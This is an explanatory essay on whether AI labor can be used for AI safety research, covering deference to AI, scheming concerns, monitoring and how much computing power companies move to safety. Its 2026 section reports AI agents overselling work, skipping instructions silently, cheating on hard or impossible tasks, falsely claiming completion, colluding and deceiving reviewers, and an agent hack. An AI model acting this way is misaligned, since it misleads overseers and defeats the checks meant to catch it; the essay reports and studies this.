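The plan to use AI for safety research is circular if the AI researcher is itself dangerous, because making it safe would require the research it is meant to produce. In *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes*, Barnett and Gillen (2024) argued that the AI researcher is likely to be dangerous. They wrote the report at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence. They argued that new science requires overcoming varied and new obstacles, and that an AI that can do this will act to achieve goals. They concluded that an AI able to automate large scientific projects will pursue unintended and catastrophic goals if developers build it with current methods.

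According to one supporter's summary, MIRI sees most of the hope in nobody building superhuman AI until there are human researchers much smarter and wiser than today's. Technology that enhances human intelligence might shorten the wait.

Carlsmith discusses a similar view, which he calls "if science then scheming". He doesn't analyze it in depth, but he notes that it makes strong predictions about what science non-scheming AIs can do. The evidence since then counts somewhat against the strongest form of this view. AI systems have made new discoveries in mathematics and beaten human researchers on some scored alignment problems, and Greenblatt does not think the faults he has seen in such systems come from intentional sabotage. But these tasks are narrower than the large projects Barnett and Gillen had in mind, so their central claim remains untested.

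If they are right, Carlsmith would look to enhanced human labor as well. This could mean brain-computer interfaces, or whole brain emulation, which would run a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer. Researchers enhanced in these ways might have human values from the start. He supports cautious work on this but worries that it would need a longer slowdown in AI development than the world will manage. Emulation is the only method he knows of that would also avoid the slowness of biological brains. AI labor could help develop it, and could produce evidence that ordinary alignment research won't be enough.

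### Deferring to AI on questions nobody can check

At some point, AI may work too fast for people to supervise its main decisions. In February 2026, Greenblatt set out how people might prepare for this in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*. He uses "deferring" to mean letting AIs do virtually all the work of building their successors, managing risks and choosing strategy. People would keep control of longer-term questions about values, such as how to govern the Earth. Deferring goes further than Carlsmith's "hand-off", which covers only alignment research.

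Greenblatt hopes for a "Basin of Good Deference", in which AIs that are aligned, wise and competent enough make the next ones better in all these respects, so the first AIs don't have to be perfect. He is fairly confident that something like this exists, but unsure how hard it is to reach.

Developers would first have to rule out scheming and anything else that makes an AI behave differently in tests than in actual use. They would then test its judgment on work that is hard to check, and improve its performance without letting it merely learn to pass the tests. They could defer to the AI gradually, with people still handling the tasks it does badly.

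Greenblatt would defer to AIs that are only a little above the minimum ability needed, which is roughly that of top human experts. Weaker AIs are less likely to scheme, and they might already run more than 30 times faster than people. A more capable AI might speed the work up 500-fold instead of 20-fold. But if people need several months to prepare for deference, the extra speed saves little time overall.

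Greenblatt thinks that with a good start, the AIs would have perhaps more than a 90 percent chance of managing the risks, even with a lead of only about a month over outside threats such as rival AI projects. Most of the difficulty lies in getting that good start. His estimate excludes the possibility that the AIs are scheming, and he says that deferring to them in a rush would be hugely risky and that buying more time would be much better.

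### How agents behaved in 2026

Two months later, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Greenblatt reported that the AIs he worked with fell well short of this. He wrote that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often oversold their work, played down problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished. When he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce and extend a published experiment, it often skipped large parts without saying so. If he then asked whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically answered at once that it hadn't. On certain very hard tasks with no clean automatic check, he saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time.

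Having a second copy of the AI review the work helped, but not reliably. The reviewer sometimes accepted misleading write-ups, occasionally even when it was told to look for that exact kind of cheating. Runs that involved cheating could also look better than runs that accomplished more. Agreement between two copies of an AI is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, as Bowkis and colleagues would expect.

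Greenblatt blames the problems he described on training that rewards the appearance of success. His experience comes from long, unsupervised runs on unusually difficult tasks, and Anthropic has released newer models since. He gave a 70 percent chance that the problems would shrink greatly within a year. But he thought similar ones would very likely persist on the tasks that are hardest to check, where experts disagree and judging an answer may be nearly as hard as producing it. He expects a future he calls "Slopolis", in which even very capable AIs produce poor work that looks good.

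In a reply, the computer scientist Wei Dai suggested that fixing this misalignment might leave a more serious problem. People can often see when an AI isn't really trying, but an AI that tries hard and still can't solve the most difficult alignment problems might produce answers that satisfy both its users and itself.

The companies' own tests also found dishonest behavior. Bowkis and colleagues cite 2026 results on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 percent of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of samples. These rates don't apply to ordinary work, since there is no honest way to succeed at an impossible task. But an agent assigned an alignment problem that nobody knows how to solve could be in a similar position.

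In 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Greenblatt and host Dwarkesh Patel debated whether this kind of reward hacking could lead superintelligent systems to take over the world. They also discussed recent incidents in which AIs colluded and deceived people. Collusion would undermine plans to have agents check one another's research, because a second agent's approval means little if the two are working together.

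## When should AI labor be turned to safety, and would companies do it?

An AI company can put its AI workers on safety research, but it can also use them to build more capable AI or rent them out to customers. Researchers disagree about when companies should start putting a large share of this labor into safety, and some doubt that companies ever will.

### Carlsmith's sweet spot

Carlsmith describes a sweet spot in which AI can greatly help safety but cannot yet disempower humanity. Better countermeasures, such as monitoring and computer security, would make it last longer, and AI labor could help build them. The sweet spot may also start earlier for some kinds of work. For example, AI might be able to help rival developers agree on limits before it can do alignment research.

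Suppose the world can pause for only one year in total. In the earlier example, safety needed 5,000 researcher-years and had 500 people working on it. A pause before the sweet spot gives those people one more year, adding 500 researcher-years. A pause during the sweet spot, when 4,500 AI workers are also on safety, adds 5,000. A pause after the sweet spot might add more, but by then the AI workers could take over, and people would depend on them choosing not to.

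Carlsmith doesn't find this argument conclusive. Developers may not have a fixed supply of restraint, and an early slowdown could make later ones easier by giving companies and governments practice in coordinating. He also thinks people are right to distrust anyone who plans to race ahead and slow down only at the last moment. The sweet spot is itself dangerous, because AI at that stage is close to being able to take over and could drive very fast capabilities research.

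There may also be no sweet spot, if AI can already disempower humanity by the time it is useful for safety. Or AI may improve so fast that the sweet spot ends before anyone can use it. Carlsmith also worries that AI will be able to automate capabilities research long before it has the skills that safety work needs. AI labor would then drive the capabilities loop while the safety loop still depended on human labor.

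Ajeya Cotra, who led technical AI safety grantmaking at Open Philanthropy in 2024, described an extreme case on the 80,000 Hours podcast in February 2026, in which AI systems might be brilliant at making the next generation learn more efficiently and good at nothing else. People could then see superintelligence coming for six months or a year without getting any help from the systems building it. Cotra thinks AI's weakness outside that task will be less severe in much of technical safety research, because it closely resembles ordinary machine learning work. She expects AI to be weaker in subjects such as moral philosophy, negotiation and policy design. Results so far fit her expectation, since agents do well on scored alignment problems and worse on work that needs judgment.

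### Starting with today's models

In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behavior, argued that automating safety work should already be a priority. He distinguished two kinds of automation. In pipeline automation, people design a procedure and AI carries it out. For instance, people might decide what a good test of a model's behavior looks like and have AI build thousands of such tests. In research automation, AI also comes up with the ideas and decides what to try. Hobbhahn thought the models of 2025 could already run many safety pipelines, but he was much more skeptical that they could do research. Anthropic's August 2026 agents, which devised their own methods, have since begun to automate research, at least on problems where results can be scored.

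His main reason for hurrying is that if AI could improve a safety method this year and nobody uses it to, next year's model will be less safe than it might have been. Some jobs will also stay slow however good AI gets, such as improving a data center's physical security, changing a company's habits, or persuading colleagues to give up computing power. And some methods have to be ready before others. A model that recognizes it is being tested may behave well only for the test, so researchers need to be able to detect or reduce that awareness before they rely on the results.

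Hobbhahn wants companies to prepare pipelines that improve on the day a new model arrives. A company that planned to use a new model to monitor other AI systems would write tests, before the model was ready, for whether it hides its abilities, colludes with other models or is badly misaligned. If the model passed, the company would start using it as a monitor immediately. Teams working on safety and other defenses would get new models before anyone used them to advance capabilities.

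Carlsmith mentions the opposite risk, which he calls premature effort. People could waste time getting a weak model to do something that a slightly better one would do far more efficiently. Hobbhahn partly agrees. He expects almost all of the preparation to be obsolete once AI matches the top safety researchers, but he wants each system to help make the next one safer in the meantime. That is a good reason to start early on pipelines, which are useful as soon as they work, and on slow jobs like physical security, but a weaker reason to build elaborate software that makes up for a fault the next model may not have.

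Greenblatt gave two further reasons to work with weaker models in *AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety work* (2025). He mostly accepts that safety research will be worth more later, when researchers can study the models that are dangerous. But developers may be unable to rule out scheming in their most capable models. The best model they can trust might then be about as capable as the models of 2025, and they would need it to monitor the others and to run experiments that a scheming model could sabotage. Greenblatt predicted that trusted models would be much more capable than that, though he was less sure of it if AI advances quickly.

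His other reason is the cost of experiments. Once AI does the research, computing power may become scarcer than labor, and it can pay to spend extra labor on making experiments smaller. Suppose an AI researcher needs 1,000 runs of a large model to set up an experiment, and the experiment itself takes a million runs of a model that size. The total is 1,001,000. If the AI researcher instead spends 10,000 runs redesigning the experiment for a model that costs a hundredth as much, the total is

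10,000 + 1,000,000/100 = 20,000

or about a fiftieth of the original cost. In practice the small experiment would usually tell researchers somewhat less than the large one. Still, a great deal of future safety research might happen on models no more capable than those of 2025, so the test setups that people build for such models now could remain useful.

### A large shift when AI automates AI research

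Cotra would also start early, but she thinks the biggest effort should come when AI begins to automate AI research, a period she calls "crunch time". By default, she says, people might then have about 12 months before AI becomes too powerful to control. She wants companies to respond by redirecting AI labor from capabilities research to safety work.

Cotra treats redirecting AI labor to safety as a less all-or-nothing version of a pause. Companies might otherwise put nearly 100 percent of their AI labor into making AI more capable, and a full pause would reduce that to 0 percent, but they could choose any share in between. Redirection also gives people something to do during a pause. Cotra would like both, and would stretch the dangerous year to ten years or more. She prefers slow progress over that time to a ten-year stop, because AI capabilities could jump suddenly when a stop ends.

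One advantage of waiting for crunch time is that AI that is good at AI research could also improve its own weak areas. A company might use it to build a system that is better at philosophy or at defending against biological weapons. But the plan works only if people notice crunch time coming and it lasts at least six months or so. If AI went from useful to vastly superhuman within days or weeks, there would be no time to redirect its labor. Cotra also thinks people should specialize now in jobs that will still be hard for AI then, such as stockpiling vaccines and protective equipment.

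Cotra says large corporations rarely make sudden changes, so a company that puts almost no AI labor into safety one month is unlikely to put half of it there the next. She hopes that safety's share of their computing power will rise steadily as AI improves. Her advice on this is close to Hobbhahn's.

### A hundred workers out of 100,000

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to rely more on AI for safety as it improves. If this fails, Cotra thinks the most likely reason is that the companies never move a large amount of AI labor to safety, rather than that alignment proves too hard or misaligned AI refuses to help. The companies have given no figures for how much AI labor they will move, and the pressure to stay ahead of competitors will be intense just when they need to move it. Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that a company might still be debating the decision when the chance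 had passed.

She imagines a company with the equivalent of 100,000 very smart human workers, only 100 of whom work on safety. That might still be more safety labor than the company had before, so it could truthfully announce a big increase while giving safety 0.1 percent of its workforce.

In the example, where the human staff fall 4,500 researcher-years short, the company's 100 AI workers add 100 in the year available and leave a gap of 4,400. Closing the whole gap would take 4,500 AI workers, or 4.5 percent of the workforce. The share needed is the earlier shortfall, divided by what all *W* of the company's AI workers could supply in the same time:

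share needed = (*N* − *P* × *T*) / (*W* × *T*)

The share rises from 4.5 percent to 9.5 percent if only six months are available. Over the original period, it rises to 49.5 percent if safety needs 50,000 researcher-years instead of 5,000. A company might easily spare 4.5 percent and still keep up with its competitors, but diverting 49.5 percent would nearly halve its capabilities work. As before, the calculation treats all researcher-years as interchangeable.

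### What might make companies do it

Cotra would like companies to report how they divide human labor, AI labor and the further training of models between safety and capabilities. Outsiders could then see whether safety's share was rising before crunch time. But she notes that such reports could create bad incentives. A company could most easily improve its figure by relabeling existing work as safety.

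A law that required half of all computing power to go to safety would have the same weakness. Regulators would have to decide what counts as safety research, and a project that makes a model follow instructions more reliably could count as safety or capabilities research. Cotra imagines auditors asking each team leader what the team is working on, and thinks regulators would need far more technical knowledge than they have today. Outside evaluators might provide it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants every frontier company to admit evaluators who would have "employee-like access" and verify its safety practices, Deutscher reported in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (2026). They could presumably check the company's figures for AI labor too.

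Amodei also wants the government to be able to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without corresponding improvements in safety and security. Regulators would then judge the result instead of counting hours spent on safety. They would still need to tell whether a model was safe enough, and Bowkis and colleagues expect people to get that kind of assessment wrong.

Companies could also agree to act together. Wiblin suggested a contract requiring each to spend 50 percent of its computing power on safety, so that none would fall behind. Cotra replied that this would probably run into "big antitrust issues", since competition law restricts agreements among rivals. Wiblin thought the government might make an exception or coordinate the companies itself. OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future*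 (2026). These standards might be easier to defend legally than a contract on computing power, but they wouldn't guarantee that companies moved any AI labor to safety.

### Could outsiders buy the labor?

Safety researchers outside the companies could do some of the work if somebody paid for the AI. Cotra said more than 80 percent of Open Philanthropy's grant money went to people's salaries. She thinks most of it might need to go to AI labor within a few years, either by paying for a company's service or by renting chips. Open Philanthropy already paid for AI subscriptions and credits for many of its grantees. She suggested tracking this spending separately, to see whether it was growing as fast as AI's abilities, and regularly testing which grantees' work AI could do.

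Spending billions of dollars this way in a few months would be hard for a foundation. At Open Philanthropy, a junior employee usually proposed a grant and two to four layers of managers considered it. Cotra doubted that this process could handle a billion-dollar decision about AI labor. If AI had already taken over much of the foundation's own work, the staff would know how useful it was and would have more help with the decision. The decision would be harder if AI were excellent at technical safety research but still poor at grantmaking, because the staff might not realize that it was time to spend.

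The AI companies might also refuse to sell access to their best models. A company with a big lead could keep its best model secret and use it to build the next one. Or it might sell access only for as much as it could gain by using the same chips for its own research. A foundation could protect itself against high prices by owning chips, or shares in companies that make them, although it would still need permission to run the best models on its chips. Cotra guessed that competition would keep good models on sale at the start of crunch time, when the leading companies would probably be within about a month of each other. She was much less sure about later, because AI that speeds up its own development could turn a small lead into a large one.

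By November 2026, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety measures could keep up, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Such a pause also keeps the newest models from outside safety researchers unless the company makes an exception for them. Hobbhahn's proposal to give trusted outside partners early access for defensive work would be one such exception. Greenblatt's argument suggests that outsiders without this access could still do experiments that need only weaker models.

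### What companies have promised and done

In 2023, OpenAI made an unusually specific pledge to give its Superalignment team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then. In May 2024, Leike resigned and wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received the promised amount. Even if OpenAI had kept its word, the pledge didn't cover computing power acquired later. If the company's total had grown tenfold, the team's share would have fallen to 2 percent.

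Anthropic has kept at least one narrower promise. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons safeguards at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to find them through its bug bounty program. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it built an automated system for this and met the goal in October, almost three months early. This system is the kind of pipeline Hobbhahn had in mind. However, Anthropic judged its own success, and the goal didn't commit it to spending any particular share of its AI labor on safety.

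Amodei argued in September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough and that companies also had to slow the growth of capabilities. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he announced several steps by Anthropic. The company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its alignment and protect its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Amodei said he might extend the delay if progress was too slow, as Johnson reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). OpenAI said it had taken a similar step. Anthropic also planned to move more than 100 additional engineers to safety. In the running example, this redirection of human labor would add about as much as Cotra's 100 AI workers.

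In the comments on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one commenter wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have moved on to later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause.

Even a real delay may gain little time. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, estimated the effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). The project's model suggests that delaying pretraining will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. In the example, two or three more days of work by 500 people and 100 AI workers would add three to five researcher-years, but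 thousands are still missing.

Another of Amodei's measures could matter more. After training a model that "advances the frontier", Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). The company calls this an experiment. Lifland estimates that keeping to the rule throughout the period of rapid progress would delay AI that fully automates AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months, on the generous assumption that the requirement starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.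 He supports the idea but would make the wait even longer, because he thinks people need many years to learn how to align superintelligence, even with AI speeding up the research.

The 14-day rule restricts only capabilities research, so Anthropic could use the new model for safety research during the wait. If all 100,000 of Cotra's imagined AI workers did nothing else for 14 days, they would supply

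100,000 × 14/365 ≈ 3,800 researcher-years

which is most of the 4,500 missing in the example. The real figure would be far lower. Testing whether the new model was safe to use would take up some of the time, and many experiments last longer than two weeks. The rule also doesn't require Anthropic to give the new model any safety work, and the company could spend the two weeks running its older models on capabilities research instead.
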